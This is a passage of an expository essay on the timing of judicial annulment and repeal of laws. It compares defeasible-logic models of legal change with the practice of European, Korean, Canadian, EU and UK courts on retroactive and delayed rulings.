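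The difference affects which conclusions carry over from one version to the next. In some variants of the logic, none do, and each version has to derive everything afresh. In others, a conclusion carries over provided that the rule behind it still exists in the new version. A disabled rule still exists, so its old conclusions can carry over, whereas those of a deleted rule cannot.

The paper's example has three facts, a, c and f, and four rules. To give the letters a meaning, suppose that a baker has opened a stall (a), holds a hygiene certificate (c) and lives on the market square (f):

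- a⇒b: whoever opens a stall is a registered trader.
- b and c⇒d: a registered trader with a hygiene certificate has a food licence.
- d⇒e: whoever has a food licence may park on the square.
- f⇒e: whoever lives on the square may park there.

In version 1, the baker is a registered trader, has a food licence and is allowed to park on the square for two separate reasons. Version 2 removes the registration rule with effect from time 10, which is also the date of the facts.

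If the removal is a repeal and conclusions carry over, nothing changes for the baker. The registration carries over to version 2 because the disabled rule still exists there, and the licence and the parking right carry over with it. But a baker who opens a stall after the repeal is not registered.

If the removal is an annulment, registration falls at once, because the rule behind it no longer exists. The food licence is harder. Nobody has annulled the licensing rule, and in version 1 the baker met all its conditions, so without further steps the licence would carry over. Governatori and Rotolo therefore trace everything that might depend on b, here d and e, and add a marker to each affected conclusion. The derivation runs as follows:

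1. The annulment establishes ann(b), which means that registration counts as annulled.
2. The licensing rule gets a copy in which ann(b) replaces b. From ann(b) and c, it follows that the licence is annulled too, or ann(d).
3. A defeater that depends on ann(d) blocks d, so the licence falls.
4. The parking rule for licence holders gets a similar copy, which provides a reason for ann(e).
5. But f supports e without any help from b or d. A further rule therefore concludes from f that e is *not* annulled, and this rule takes priority over the copy in step 4.
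6. Since ann(e) fails, nothing blocks e, and it follows from f⇒e as before.

The baker loses the registration and the licence but may still park. The results are:

| | Version 1 | Repeal, conclusions carry over | Repeal, no carry-over | Annulment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered trader (b) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Food licence (d) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| May park (e) | Yes | Yes | Yes, through f | Yes, through f |

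The paper has two slips here. In one place it uses the sign for a disabled rule where the construction needs the sign for a deleted rule, and its last step lists ann(e) as proved although the argument requires the opposite.

The two right-hand columns are identical, so a repeal that reaches back to the date of the facts has the same results as an annulment if no conclusions carry over. In this example, the carry-over is therefore the only difference between the two. An ordinary repeal does not need it, because if version 2 disables the registration rule only from time 20, the rule is still in force at time 10 on the inner time line. A court can then apply the rule to the baker in the usual way, which is the saving reading of ex nunc.

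The cut-off reading, on which courts may no longer apply the law but completed payments stand, is harder to reproduce because the model has no built-in way to represent whether a case is closed, which matters a great deal to lawyers. In the logic, a conclusion counts as drawn as soon as it follows from the facts and the rules, even if no court has ruled and nobody has paid. The florist's unpaid debt would therefore carry over, as would the baker's obligation. To cancel the florist's debt without refunding the baker, the model would have to record payments and judgments as separate facts and keep only the conclusions that rest on them.

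### When only some effects should survive

Governatori and Rotolo's example of the needy tenant falls between full repeal and full annulment. After the retroactive repeal of the old income rule, someone with 4,000 euros should arguably keep the free council house but no longer be classified as needy, a status that would now bring medical aid.

The first paper handles this by blocking "needy" and introducing a new term in its place, which one might read as "formerly needy". Every existing rule that mentions needy people, including the housing rule, gets a copy for the formerly needy, and the tenant keeps the house through that copy. If the legislature adds the medical aid rule after the repeal, that rule has no copy, so the tenant gets no medical aid.

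As printed, the definition wrongly introduces the stand-in without any condition, so someone with an income of 40,000 euros would also count as formerly needy and could claim a house. This is the same kind of mistake that made the tax rule apply to everyone. Making the stand-in depend on the old condition, an income below 5,000 euros, would fix it. Governatori and Rotolo had a different reservation, that the method always blocks the direct effect of the repealed rule, while some repeals should leave even that effect in place.

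The two time lines allow a neater solution. In the baker's case, the food licence would have survived the deletion of the registration rule if nobody had added the markers. For the tenant, that is the desired result. Deleting the income rule removes the classification, but if the housing rule gets no marker, the right to the house carries over from the old version. The right to medical aid cannot carry over, because the old version had no medical aid rule, and in the new version nobody with an income of 4,000 euros counts as needy.

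Whoever places the markers thus decides which effects survive, as a court or legislature does when it limits a retroactive removal. The logic cannot supply the reasons for that decision. It can show that the tenant's house depended on the classification, but whether the tenant should keep it anyway depends on considerations such as reliance and fairness, which the example's facts and rules do not include.

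### A prime minister and a limitation period

The same approach can change how much time counts as having passed. *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision* (Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues, 2021), which Governatori and Rotolo co-wrote, applies it to an Italian act of 23 July 2008. The act suspended criminal proceedings against the prime minister and three other senior office-holders while they were in office. Under the Italian Penal Code, such a suspension also stops the limitation period, and an offence lapses when that period expires.

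In the paper's example, prosecutors accused a prime minister in 2007 of taking bribes at the beginning of 2006. The act is removed on 1 January 2011. If parliament repealed it, the new version contains a rule that is disabled from 2011. The suspension of the limitation period between 2008 and 2011 stands, so only two and a half years of the period have passed. If the Constitutional Court annulled the act, the new version contains no such rule from 2008 onwards. As seen from 2011, the suspension never happened and five years have passed.

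The annulment therefore helps the person whom the unconstitutional act had protected, because it brings the alleged offence closer to lapsing. The calculation is correct for the rules in the example, but a court might well refuse to accept it. Prosecutors could not proceed while the act was in force, and it seems unfair to count that time against them just because the act later turned out to be invalid. This is another example of what Chief Justice Hughes called an operative fact. The model would give a more sensible answer with a rule that stops the limitation period whenever prosecutors are in fact unable to act, but someone would have to notice the problem and add that rule.

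### Is the second time line necessary?

The 2008 papers concluded that revising a set of undated rules was a poor way to represent legal change, especially retroactive change. Rotolo later softened this conclusion in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic* (2010), which finds that, under some restrictions, techniques from *base revision* can capture significant aspects of annulment, repeal and derogation (making exceptions). Base revision changes the explicitly stated rules and then works out their consequences again, instead of editing the list of consequences.

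That is plausible for the simpler cases. If a court annuls the registration rule and we only want to know the baker's current legal position, we can delete the rule and start again from the facts. The baker loses the registration and the licence but keeps the parking right, and we don't need the markers. We need them only when conclusions normally carry over between versions and the annulment has to stop some of them.

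Tamargo and colleagues describe another simplification, which attaches intervals to norms and adjusts them when the law changes. If a norm is effective from 2001 to 2008 and a contradictory one is added in 2006, the older norm's interval becomes 2001 to 2005. This resembles Schmill's idea of filling in an end date. In a longer example, people who were unemployed from 1980 to 1983 get a tax exemption for 1984 to 1986. A new government revokes it for 1985 and 1986, an agreement with the unions restores it for 1985, and the legislature then abolishes it for both years.

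The final rule grants an exemption for 1984 only. That is all a tax office needs to know to send out bills. A court deciding whether someone acted lawfully by claiming the exemption for 1985 while the agreement with the unions was in effect also needs to know how the law looked to the taxpayer on the day of the claim. The intervals don't record this. They record only when a norm can have effects and when those effects hold.

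The same point applies to the legal databases that de Martim discussed in 2026. A database can give two correct answers about whether a statute was in force on a past date if a court has since annulled the statute, so the query also has to include the date from which the user is looking back.

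## Default rules of constitutional courts and their exceptions

A court that annuls a law retroactively must still decide which of the law's past effects survive. In countries with a constitutional court, the constitution or the court's statute usually settles part of this in advance by setting a default rule and some exceptions. Friedhelm Hufen, a German constitutional lawyer, surveyed the European Union's member states in 2008. According to *The Temporal Limitation of Judicial Decisions* (2013), 64% of the states whose courts could review statutes applied rulings against a statute ex nunc by default, 24% applied them retroactively, and 12% decided case by case.

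### Six starting rules

In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court voids an unconstitutional statute under section 78 of its governing act. According to the Court's *Effect of decisions*, the legal effect is the same as if parliament had never enacted it. In some cases the Court only declares the statute incompatible with the constitution and lets it apply for a while longer.

Annulment in Belgium is also ex tunc by default. Under the Belgian Constitutional Court's *Loi spéciale du 6 janvier 1989 sur la Cour constitutionnelle* (1989), anyone with an interest has six months from a statute's publication to ask the Court to annul it. The Court annuls provisions in about 40% of such cases. According to a text from the Belgian Constitutional Court (2019), an annulled norm is treated as though it had never existed. However, the Court may specify which effects of the annulled statute remain, either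 permanently or for a limited time.

An ordinary Belgian court can also ask the Constitutional Court during a lawsuit whether a statute is constitutional. A ruling that the statute is unconstitutional binds every court that deals with that lawsuit, but it does not annul the statute. Anyone with an interest then has a new period of six months to apply for annulment.

Austria still follows the design that Kelsen helped to draft. In 1948, its Constitutional Court held that unconstitutional statutes have legal effect until the Court annuls them, according to a summary on gesetzefinden.at (1948). Article 140 of the Constitution, in the English text on Legislationline, provides for annulment ex nunc, which the Court can delay by up to 18 months. Unless the Court rules otherwise, the statute continues to govern earlier facts, except in the case that triggered the annulment. If the Court postpones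 the annulment, the statute also governs facts that arise before the annulment takes effect.

Italy's rule looks similar, but Italy, unlike Austria, has adopted the cut-off reading of ex nunc. Under Article 136 of the Constitution, an unconstitutional statute ceases to have effect on the day after the Constitutional Court publishes its decision. A law of 1953 bars courts from applying the statute from that day on, and Italian courts take this ban to cover earlier facts too.

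France had almost no need for a default rule on when annulment takes effect before its constitutional reform of 2008, because the Constitutional Council generally examined statutes before they came into force. Since 2010, a party to a lawsuit has been able to challenge a statute already in force. Under Article 62 of the Constitution, a successful challenge repeals the statute on the day the Council publishes its decision, or on a later date that it chooses. The Council also decides how far people can challenge the effects the statute has already had.

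Under Article 47 of South Korea's Constitutional Court Act, an unconstitutional statute loses its effect from the day of the Court's decision, except that criminal provisions lose their effect retroactively.

| | Provision | Starting rule | Other open cases | Final decisions | Final convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Court Act, sections 78–79 | Ex tunc | Benefit | Stand, but nobody may enforce them | Courts can reopen them |
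| Belgium | Special act of 1989, articles 8–18 | Ex tunc | Benefit | Open to challenge for six months | Open to challenge for six months |
| Austria | Constitution, Article 140 | Ex nunc, or up to 18 months later | Benefit only if the Court says so | Stand | Stand |
| Italy | Constitution, Article 136; law of 1953, article 30 | Ex nunc | Benefit | Stand | Punishment ends |
| France | Constitution, Article 62 | Ex nunc, or later | Normally benefit | Normally stand | Normally stand |
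| South Korea | Court Act, Article 47 | Ex nunc; ex tunc for criminal provisions | Usually benefit | Stand | Retrial possible, within a time limit |

### The triggering case and other open cases

Under all three European ex nunc systems, the person whose case led to the ruling normally benefits from it. Austria is the strictest. According to the Austrian Constitutional Court's *Functions*, the annulled provision can never be applied to the triggering case. According to a headnote from Austria's Administrative Court, JUSLINE's *RS Vwgh 2020/5/18 Ra 2018/15/0121* (2020), judges should decide that case as if the provision had already left the legal system when the facts occurred. In the formal model, Austria changes the past version of the law for that litigant only.

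In practice, slightly more cases benefit from the annulment. The Constitutional Court treats a similar case as a triggering case if it was already pending before the Court when the oral hearing began, or when the judges began their deliberations if there was no hearing. It can also extend the benefit to earlier facts in general. According to another headnote from the Administrative Court, on JUSLINE (2018), this power is not limited to particular periods or persons. But the Constitutional Court has to use it expressly. Otherwise, the old statute governs everyone else's earlier facts.

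In other countries, the default rule itself covers more people. In two decisions of 25 March 2011, the French Constitutional Council held that a ruling should in principle benefit the person who raised the question, and that courts may not apply the unconstitutional statute in other cases still pending on the day the ruling is published. In Italy, a ruling applies to past matters unless they have been closed by a final judgment, an expired deadline or something similar. The Korean Constitutional Court accepted in 1993 that a ruling must apply retroactively to the case that prompted it and to pending cases that depend on the same provision, although Article 47 does not mention them.

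Belgium needs no such exception when an annulment is fully retroactive. But when the Court preserves the annulled statute's past effects, the person who won the case might gain nothing. *The Temporal Limitation of Judicial Decisions* records two rulings in which the Court avoided this. In 1992, it exempted the case that had first led to the finding of unconstitutionality, and in 2008 it kept the annulment retroactive for the party who had applied for it.

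### Final decisions

A final decision is one that nobody can appeal any longer. Most systems leave such decisions alone even when they treat the law behind them as void. Section 79 of the German act, in the English text of the ACE Project's *Law on the Federal Constitutional Court*, combines three rules for non-criminal cases:

- The decision remains unaffected.
- Nobody may enforce it any more.
- Nobody may reclaim money paid under it as unjust enrichment, the usual ground for recovering a payment that had no legal basis.

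Suppose a German court has ordered a tenant to pay 3,000 euros under a statute that the Constitutional Court later voids. If the tenant has paid 1,000 euros by then, the creditor keeps it but cannot send a bailiff for the remaining 2,000. If the creditor tries, the tenant can ask a court to stop the enforcement.

This compromise is reasonable because sending a bailiff is a new use of state power, and the state should not use its power to enforce a law that its highest court has declared void. Returning the 1,000, by contrast, would disturb a settled matter. But the compromise favours people who resist or delay payment over those who obey a judgment promptly, just as Irish tax law favoured couples who had not paid.

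Under Belgian law, the parties to a civil case have six months after the annulment appears in the official gazette to ask the court that decided the case to withdraw its judgment. People can also challenge administrative decisions based on the annulled law, even if the normal deadline passed long ago. According to Mondaq, annulment also reopens the period for complaints against tax assessments that nobody could otherwise appeal any more.

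The Belgian rule is fairer to those who paid, but it exposes people who won their cases years ago to new litigation. The six-month limit reduces the uncertainty without removing it, because nobody knows in advance which statutes the Court will annul. The risk is much easier to justify when the state has to return a tax than when a private creditor has to return money it may have spent long ago. The Court can reduce this risk by preserving an annulled law's effects, if the judges foresee the problem.

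### Convictions

Most of these systems make an exception to the finality of decisions that impose punishment. In Germany, a convicted person can seek to have the case reopened if the judgment rests on a law that the Constitutional Court has declared void or incompatible with the constitution, or if the Court has declared the judgment's interpretation of a law incompatible with the constitution. The Court justifies this exception by the serious consequences of criminal proceedings.

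Under Belgian law, the public prosecutor must ask the court to withdraw a conviction based on an annulled rule. The convicted person can also ask, as can a spouse, parent, child or sibling if that person has died. When the court withdraws the conviction, it orders the state to refund any fine that was not due, with interest, and a person who was wrongly detained can claim compensation. If the annulment has brought an older criminal law back into force, the court can convict under that law instead, but cannot impose a heavier penalty than before. This limits the harm Kelsen foresaw from an annulment that revives an old prohibition, although it does not protect someone who faces trial for the first time.

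In Italy, the sentence and all the criminal effects of a conviction end once the Constitutional Court strikes down the law behind it. South Korea allows a retrial, but since 2014 a ruling that strikes down a criminal provision has applied retroactively only from the day after the Constitutional Court last upheld that provision. In February 2015, the Court struck down the adultery law, which it had last upheld on 30 October 2008. Someone convicted in 2010 of adultery committed that year could therefore seek a retrial, but someone convicted in 2007 could not.

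The Korean limit prevents a new ruling from reopening decades of convictions under an old law. It also fits the idea that a restriction can become unconstitutional as society changes, in which case the Court's earlier rulings were right when it made them. But if the Court was wrong in 2008, a person convicted in 2007 suffered the same wrong as someone convicted after that ruling, and is denied a remedy because of the Court's own error.

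France's Constitutional Council struck down the provision criminalizing sexual harassment on 4 May 2012 because it did not define the offense clearly enough. The ruling took effect immediately and applied to every case without a final judgment. Prosecutions under the provision therefore ended, but convictions that were already final stood.

By contrast, in Germany, Belgium, Italy and South Korea, someone in the position of A., the Irish prisoner, could challenge the conviction or the sentence, even though ex nunc repeal is the default in two of those countries. A legal system can therefore release prisoners convicted under an unconstitutional law without accepting the doctrine that the law was void from the start.

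### Limits under the European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights does not require any one of these default rules. In *X v. Austria*, the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints under the Convention, accepted that a state may annul a law ex nunc and continue to apply it to earlier facts. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view of its own rulings in *Marckx v. Belgium* (1979). It found that Belgian family law discriminated against children born outside marriage, but held that legal certainty excused Belgium from reopening legal acts and situations that predated the judgment. It noted that some states with constitutional courts similarly limited the retroactive effect of annulments.

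A stricter rule applies to criminal penalties. Franco Scoppola killed his wife in Italy in September 1999. From January 2000, Italian law replaced life imprisonment with 30 years for defendants who agreed to a summary trial, and Scoppola asked for one that February. On 24 November 2000, a judge sentenced him to 30 years. On the same day, a government decree brought back life imprisonment for the gravest cases tried this way, and an appeal court later gave him a life sentence.

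In *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 2)* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six that Italy had violated Article 7 of the Convention by denying Scoppola the 30-year maximum sentence. That maximum had not applied on the day of the killing and no longer applied on appeal, but the Court held that if the criminal law changes between the offence and the final judgment, courts must apply the version most favourable to the defendant. The U.S. Supreme Court had reached the opposite result for the repealed mandatory sentence in *Bradley*.

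*Scoppola* concerned laws that a legislature or government had changed, and it is less clear how the principle applies when a court annuls a criminal law ex nunc. The European Court reasoned that a state should not impose a penalty it now considers excessive. That reasoning applies even more strongly to an annulled penalty, since the state had no right to prescribe it in the first place. On that reasoning, the Austrian practice of applying an annulled law to earlier facts is much harder to defend for a criminal trial than for an unpaid fee, and *X v. Austria* gives the practice only limited support.

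The principle does not apply after a final judgment, but Italy also gave relief to other prisoners who had asked for a summary trial during the favourable period in 2000 and were serving final life sentences. In 2013, the Italian Constitutional Court struck down the relevant part of the decree so that judges could reduce those sentences to 30 years.

### Do the two models converge?

Mauro Cappelletti argued in *Judicial Review in the Contemporary World* (1971) that practical needs had brought the American and Austrian models closer. American courts had started with full retroactivity and then begun to limit it, while Austria had started with ex nunc repeal and made an exception for the case that prompted the review.

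Determann and Heintzen compared the American and German courts and found that the U.S. Supreme Court generally treats an unconstitutional statute as void but has developed other responses similar to the German ones, despite a very different tradition. This is good evidence that nullity has proved too rigid in both countries. It is weaker evidence on whether ex tunc and ex nunc systems converge, because nullity is the default in both courts.

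Suppose a constitutional court annuls the fee law on 1 July of year 2, without postponing the annulment or making any special order about the past. The city had sent each stallholder a formal fee notice in year 1. The florist did not pay and challenged the notice, and that case led to the review. A butcher paid but also challenged the notice, and an administrative tribunal has not yet decided the case. The baker paid and the grocer did not, but neither challenged the notice. The deadline for a challenge has passed for both of them and for the fishmonger, who paid the fine of 200.

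| | Germany | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Florist: triggering case, unpaid | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
| Butcher: paid, case still open | City returns 500 | City keeps 500 |
| Grocer: unpaid, notice final | City may not collect | Owes 500 |
| Baker: paid, notice final | City keeps 500 | City keeps 500 |
| Fishmonger: paid, fine final | Can seek a refund if the fine was a criminal conviction | City keeps 200 |
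| City's total | 500 or 700 | 1,700 |

The two systems treat the florist and the baker, whom the best-known exceptions concern, the same way, but they treat the butcher, the grocer and perhaps the fishmonger differently. As a result, the Austrian city ends up with at least 1,000 more. If the fee applied to thousands of traders, most of the money at stake could belong to people in these groups.

The Austrian Court could narrow the gap by extending the annulment to earlier facts. The butcher would then get the money back, though the grocer's final notice would probably stand. Courts can therefore reach similar results case by case, but the default rule applies unless they make an exception, and whoever wants one must persuade them.

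The labels are also a poor guide to the results. In Belgium, an ex tunc system like Germany, the baker and the grocer could both challenge their notices within six months, and the fishmonger could challenge the fine. If everyone acted in time, the city would keep nothing. Italy is an ex nunc system like Austria, but the butcher would get a refund in Italy. A trader whose case is still open gets the same result in Italy as in Germany, while one who paid and let the deadline pass gets the same result in Germany as in Austria.

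Cappelletti is therefore right about the direction in which these systems have moved from their pure forms, but his claim is wrong if it means that the choice of system no longer affects who gets the money.

### Favouring those who sued first

The butcher has good reason to object to the Austrian result, because both the butcher and the florist challenged their notices and the florist's case merely reached the Constitutional Court first. In 1971, U.S. Supreme Court Justice John Marshall Harlan II made the same objection to rulings that help only one of several defendants, comparing the practice to "fishing one case from the stream of appellate review" and letting similar cases flow past. The Supreme Court accepted the objection in *Griffith v. Kentucky* (1987) for criminal cases still open on direct review.

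German law also produces unequal results. If a constitutional complaint against a final judgment succeeds, that judgment is overturned, but other people's final judgments under the same law stand. Those people at least had a chance to complain, whereas in Austria the butcher did complain and still loses.

The usual reply is that few people will challenge an unconstitutional law if winning gets them nothing, because a lawsuit takes time and money while everyone benefits from the law's removal. *The Temporal Limitation of Judicial Decisions* recounts the Belgian lawyer Patrick Henry's remark that litigants who gain nothing from winning must settle for "the satisfaction of having contributed to the advancement of legal science". Kelsen's version of the argument concerned judges, but Austrian litigants can now apply to the Constitutional Court themselves. Since 2015, this has included parties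 appealing against a first-instance judgment, so litigants' incentives matter more than they did in 1930.

The reply justifies rewarding the florist but not refusing the butcher. Someone deciding whether to sue rarely knows whose case will reach the Court first. If ten traders challenge the fee and only one of them can benefit, each has on average a one-in-ten chance of saving 500, which is worth 50. If everyone with an open case benefits, each saves the full 500. The French and Italian rules therefore give people a stronger reason to sue than the Austrian one, and they treat everyone who sues the same way.

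The argument is stronger against the baker, who never sued. If traders who do nothing also recover their money, each has a reason to wait for someone else to bring the case. Suppose the case costs 2,000. No trader would spend that to save 500, but five traders who shared the cost would each pay 400 and gain 100. Under the Belgian rule, each of the five would do even better by staying out and claiming the 500 after the others had won. This problem is less serious if constitutional cases usually come from trade associations or companies with large tax bills. They may sue anyway, and then excluding the baker does little to encourage lawsuits.

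Applying an annulment to the triggering case can make a party lose, although it is supposed to be a reward. In an Austrian case summarised on JUSLINE (2008), a woman claimed a payment that the city of Innsbruck made on the death of an official, and the city refused. The Constitutional Court annulled the provision that created the payment. Since no court may apply an annulled provision in the triggering case, her claim then had no legal basis and she lost. The Constitutional Court had no power to make an exception for her.

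The Austrian Constitution offers only narrow protection against such results. The Court normally has to annul a whole law if the wrong legislature passed it or the authorities promulgated it unconstitutionally, but not when this would clearly harm the party whose case led to the review. Someone whom a law unfairly excludes from a benefit may therefore have a reason not to challenge the law, because a successful challenge could take the benefit away from everyone instead of extending it to them.

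## Delayed and forward-only rulings

Default rules don't suit every case, so courts sometimes set the timing of a ruling themselves. A *delayed* ruling keeps a defective rule in force until a later date. A *forward-only*, or prospective, ruling leaves the rule's past effects in place. A court can do either without the other. It can delay a ruling that will annul the rule from the start once it takes effect, or make a forward-only ruling that takes effect immediately.

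### A province almost without statutes

The Manitoba Act of 1870 required the Canadian province to enact and publish its laws in English and French. Starting in 1890, Manitoba passed most of its laws in English alone for nearly a century. In the *Manitoba Language Rights Reference* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada held that these laws were invalid.

If the Court had stopped there, Manitoba would have lost nearly every statute it had passed since 1890, including those governing its courts, town councils and professional licences. The legislature might not have been able to pass them again, because its members had been elected under English-only election laws. *Reference re Language Rights under the Manitoba Act 1870*, a summary of the case, describes the danger as a legal vacuum and "consequent legal chaos".

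The Court therefore treated the laws as valid for the minimum time needed to translate, re-enact and publish them. It drew on two older doctrines. The de facto doctrine, which had protected the acts of the wrongly appointed judge in South Carolina, could save much of what officials had already done, but it could not give the statutes force from then on. For that, the Court relied on *state necessity*, under which courts elsewhere had upheld emergency measures when nobody could follow the constitution's procedures.

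The minimum period turned out to be long. The Court first gave the province until the end of 1988 for laws in current use and until the end of 1990 for the rest. The Supreme Court of Canada's docket shows that the parties agreed in April 1992 to another extension, to 15 July. By then, French-speaking residents had waited almost seven years since the ruling. But any law Manitoba passed only in English after the judgment was void at once, so the province could not use the extra time to repeat the violation.

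The case for delay was about as strong as one can imagine, because immediate invalidity might have disabled the only body that could repair the defect. Canadian courts later suspended rulings for much weaker reasons, often for a year and with little explanation. In *Ontario (Attorney General) v. G* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada tightened the practice by requiring governments to justify each suspension. G had committed sexual offences while mentally ill, and a court had found him not criminally responsible. He still had to report to Ontario's sex offender registry for life, although some convicted offenders could get off it. The Court gave Ontario 12 months to rewrite the law, so that dangerous people would not drop off the registry in the meantime, but it exempted G immediately.

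### Incompatible with the constitution but not void

In the Innsbruck case, the Austrian court annulled the payment that the claimant wanted, so she did not receive it even though her constitutional argument succeeded. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can avoid this result by declaring a law incompatible with the constitution without voiding it. If a law gives a benefit to one group and unfairly excludes another, voiding it takes the benefit from the first group without helping the second. A declaration of incompatibility lets parliament choose whether to extend, abolish or redesign the benefit. The Court developed the technique itself, and parliament recognised it in the Court's governing act in 1970.

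On its own, such a declaration stops courts and officials from applying the law. Pending cases wait until parliament passes a new law, which normally covers them too. If the Court wants the old law to apply in the meantime, it has to add an order to that effect.

The Court did so in 2018 for the property tax. Tax offices in western Germany still used land and building values from 1964, which had become so inaccurate that owners of similar properties paid very different amounts. The Court gave parliament until the end of 2019 to pass a new law and let the old values apply until the end of 2024 at the latest. The tax brought in about 14 billion euros a year for local authorities, and officials had to revalue some 35 million properties. Parliament met its deadline and the new tax began in 2025, so owners paid an unconstitutional tax for more than six years after the ruling.

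The Court can also apply a ruling to only part of the past. Germany used to charge interest of 0.5% a month on late-assessed taxes, even when market rates were near zero. In 2021, the Court held that this rate had been unconstitutional since 2014, but it let the rate stand for periods up to the end of 2018 to protect public budgets. Nobody could apply the rate to periods from 2019 onward, for which parliament later set a rate of 0.15% a month. Someone who owed interest on 10,000 euros throughout 2018 therefore paid 600 euros for that year, while the same debt cost 180 euros for 2019 if the assessment was still open.

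In a decision published in November 2025, the Court found that Berlin had paid civil servants in its main pay scale too little in most of the grades and years the Court examined between 2008 and 2020. Berlin has until 31 March 2027 to correct this, but it owes back pay only to those who had contested their pay in time and whose claims are still open.

### Three months for the Bundesbank

Since 2015, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks of the euro area had bought government bonds under a programme meant to raise inflation towards 2%. By November 2019, they held 2.09 trillion euros' worth under it. *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, summarises the court's ruling that the ECB had exceeded its powers because it had not shown that it had weighed the programme's side effects,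 such as losses for savers, against its monetary aims. The EU's court had already approved the programme, but the German judges considered that approval untenable and refused to follow it.

The German court could not annul an ECB decision for the whole euro area, but it could forbid German bodies to take part. It gave the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, a transition period of up to three months to coordinate with the other central banks. After that, the Bundesbank had to stop buying bonds and plan a gradual sale of those it held, unless the ECB adopted a new decision showing that the programme was proportionate.

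The delay gave the ECB time to supply the missing justification. It also avoided an abrupt German withdrawal, which could have disturbed the bond market before anyone knew whether the purchases themselves were excessive. The ECB provided further documents, the German parliament accepted them in July 2020, and the Bundesbank never stopped the purchases that the Court had declared unlawful. In 2021, the Court rejected applications to enforce its ruling. That outcome is defensible if the documents really showed the weighing the Court had asked for, but three months gave the ECB little time to do anything except justify what it was already doing.

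### What the EU court preserves

When the European Court of Justice annuls an EU act, the act is void from the start. But the Court may specify, under Article 264 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which of the act's effects still stand.

The Court used this power in *Kadi* (2008). The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a United Nations committee had listed as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda. Nobody had told him the evidence against him, so the Court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, but kept it in effect for up to three months. Otherwise Kadi could have moved the money before the EU could hear him, and the freeze might yet have turned out to be justified. The European Commission used the time to send him a summary of reasons and list him again. The EU's courts annulled the second listing too, but Kadi's money was still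 frozen in 2012, when the United Nations took him off its list. A delay that allows a fair hearing is reasonable, but this one left Kadi with almost no practical benefit from his 2008 win.

The Court has also limited the retroactive effect of rulings that interpret a provision rather than annul it. Gabrielle Defrenne, a flight attendant with the Belgian airline Sabena, earned less than male colleagues who did the same work. She relied on a treaty article on equal pay to claim the difference for 1963 to 1966, which was 12,716 Belgian francs. In *Defrenne v Sabena* (1976), the European Court of Justice held that workers could rely on that article directly against their employers. Since an interpretation states what a provision has always meant, women across the original member states could have claimed arrears from the early 1960s, and those in the three newer states from January 1973.

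The Court ruled out claims for pay periods before the date of its judgment, except for workers who had already gone to court or made an equivalent claim, so Defrenne got her money. The Court relied on legal certainty. Britain and Ireland had warned of the cost to employers, but the judges gave more weight to the Commission's having tolerated unequal pay for years without suing any government. Employers could have inferred from this that the article did not yet bind them.

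No treaty provision allowed the Court to limit an interpretation in this way, and the Court later restricted the practice. It now asks whether the people concerned acted in good faith and whether a retroactive ruling would cause serious difficulties. Düsterhaus (2016) reviewed forty years of such cases and traces both the justification for these limits and their boundaries to the Court's responsibility, shared with national judges, to protect legitimate expectations.

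### The British power of 2022

British courts once refused to delay rulings. In January 2010, the UK Supreme Court struck down government orders that froze the assets of suspected terrorists. The Treasury asked the Court to suspend the ruling so that banks would not release the money. In *Ahmed v HM Treasury (No 2)*, the Court refused because the orders had never been valid. A suspension would not have changed the law and would only have misled the banks. Parliament passed a temporary replacement six days later.

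The *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* removed that obstacle for courts in England and Wales. Those courts still cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but when they quash an official decision or regulation, they may now postpone the quashing or limit its retroactive effect. To the extent that the court upholds the unlawful decision or regulation, everyone must treat it as though its validity "were, and always had been, unimpaired", a legal fiction that answers the Supreme Court's objection.

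A postponed order does not by itself protect the past. Once it takes effect, it reaches back to the beginning and also covers the period of the delay. Suppose the stall fee rested on a council byelaw and a court quashed the byelaw on 1 July of year 2:

| Order | Baker's fee, year 1 | Cheesemonger's fee, September of year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Never owed | Never owed |
| Suspended until 1 January of year 3 | Owed until then, afterwards treated as never owed | Owed until then, afterwards treated as never owed |
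| Forward-only | Owed | Not owed |
| Suspended and forward-only | Owed | Owed |

Only the last row matches the pro futuro removal of the fee law. In the second row, the delay gives the council time to write a new byelaw or set money aside for refunds, but the council cannot keep the fees.

Ministers had proposed making forward-only orders the default for regulations (Kohli and Calzavara, 2026, *Remedies in Judicial Review*), but the Act leaves the choice to the judge. Before making a suspended or forward-only order, the judge must consider the nature of the defect, the needs of good administration, and the interests of both those who would benefit from the quashing and those who relied on the unlawful act. The Law Society's *Judicial review reform* welcomes this discretion and supports suspended orders if courts keep them for exceptional cases.

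Courts have rarely used the power. Kohli and Calzavara, both barristers, counted one civil case by June 2026, almost four years after the power came into force. They also found two criminal cases, from 2024 and 2025, in which judges quashed decisions on how long a defendant could be held before trial but suspended their orders so that a court could first reconsider bail. They give no example of a forward-only order.

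The civil case concerned children who had arrived alone in Dover to seek asylum. Kent County Council had a duty to house them, but from July 2021 it no longer took in all of them, and the Home Office put many in hotels. In 2023, after the charity ECPAT UK sued, Mr Justice Chamberlain found that the two agreements behind this arrangement were unlawful. According to the High Court's *ECPAT Judgment No.4* (2024), he quashed one agreement and part of the other but suspended both orders for three weeks, until 18 August 2023, and later briefly extended one suspension. Landmark Chambers' *Arrangements to limit and reallocate unaccompanied asylum seeking children declared unlawful* reports that all parties agreed an immediate stop would have been counterproductive, because it would have blocked the transfer of children from the hotels into the care of other councils.

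The judge attached four conditions to one suspension and six to the other. The Act does not specify what happens if an authority breaks one. *Remedial Discretion in Judicial Review* (2024), a note in a Cambridge law journal, suggests that the quashing might take effect at once, or that the authority might be in contempt of court. Chamberlain avoided the question by calling the parties back with evidence of their progress and then ordering them to take specific steps. This kept the delay short and tied it to the children's needs, but few claimants can afford the several hearings it took.

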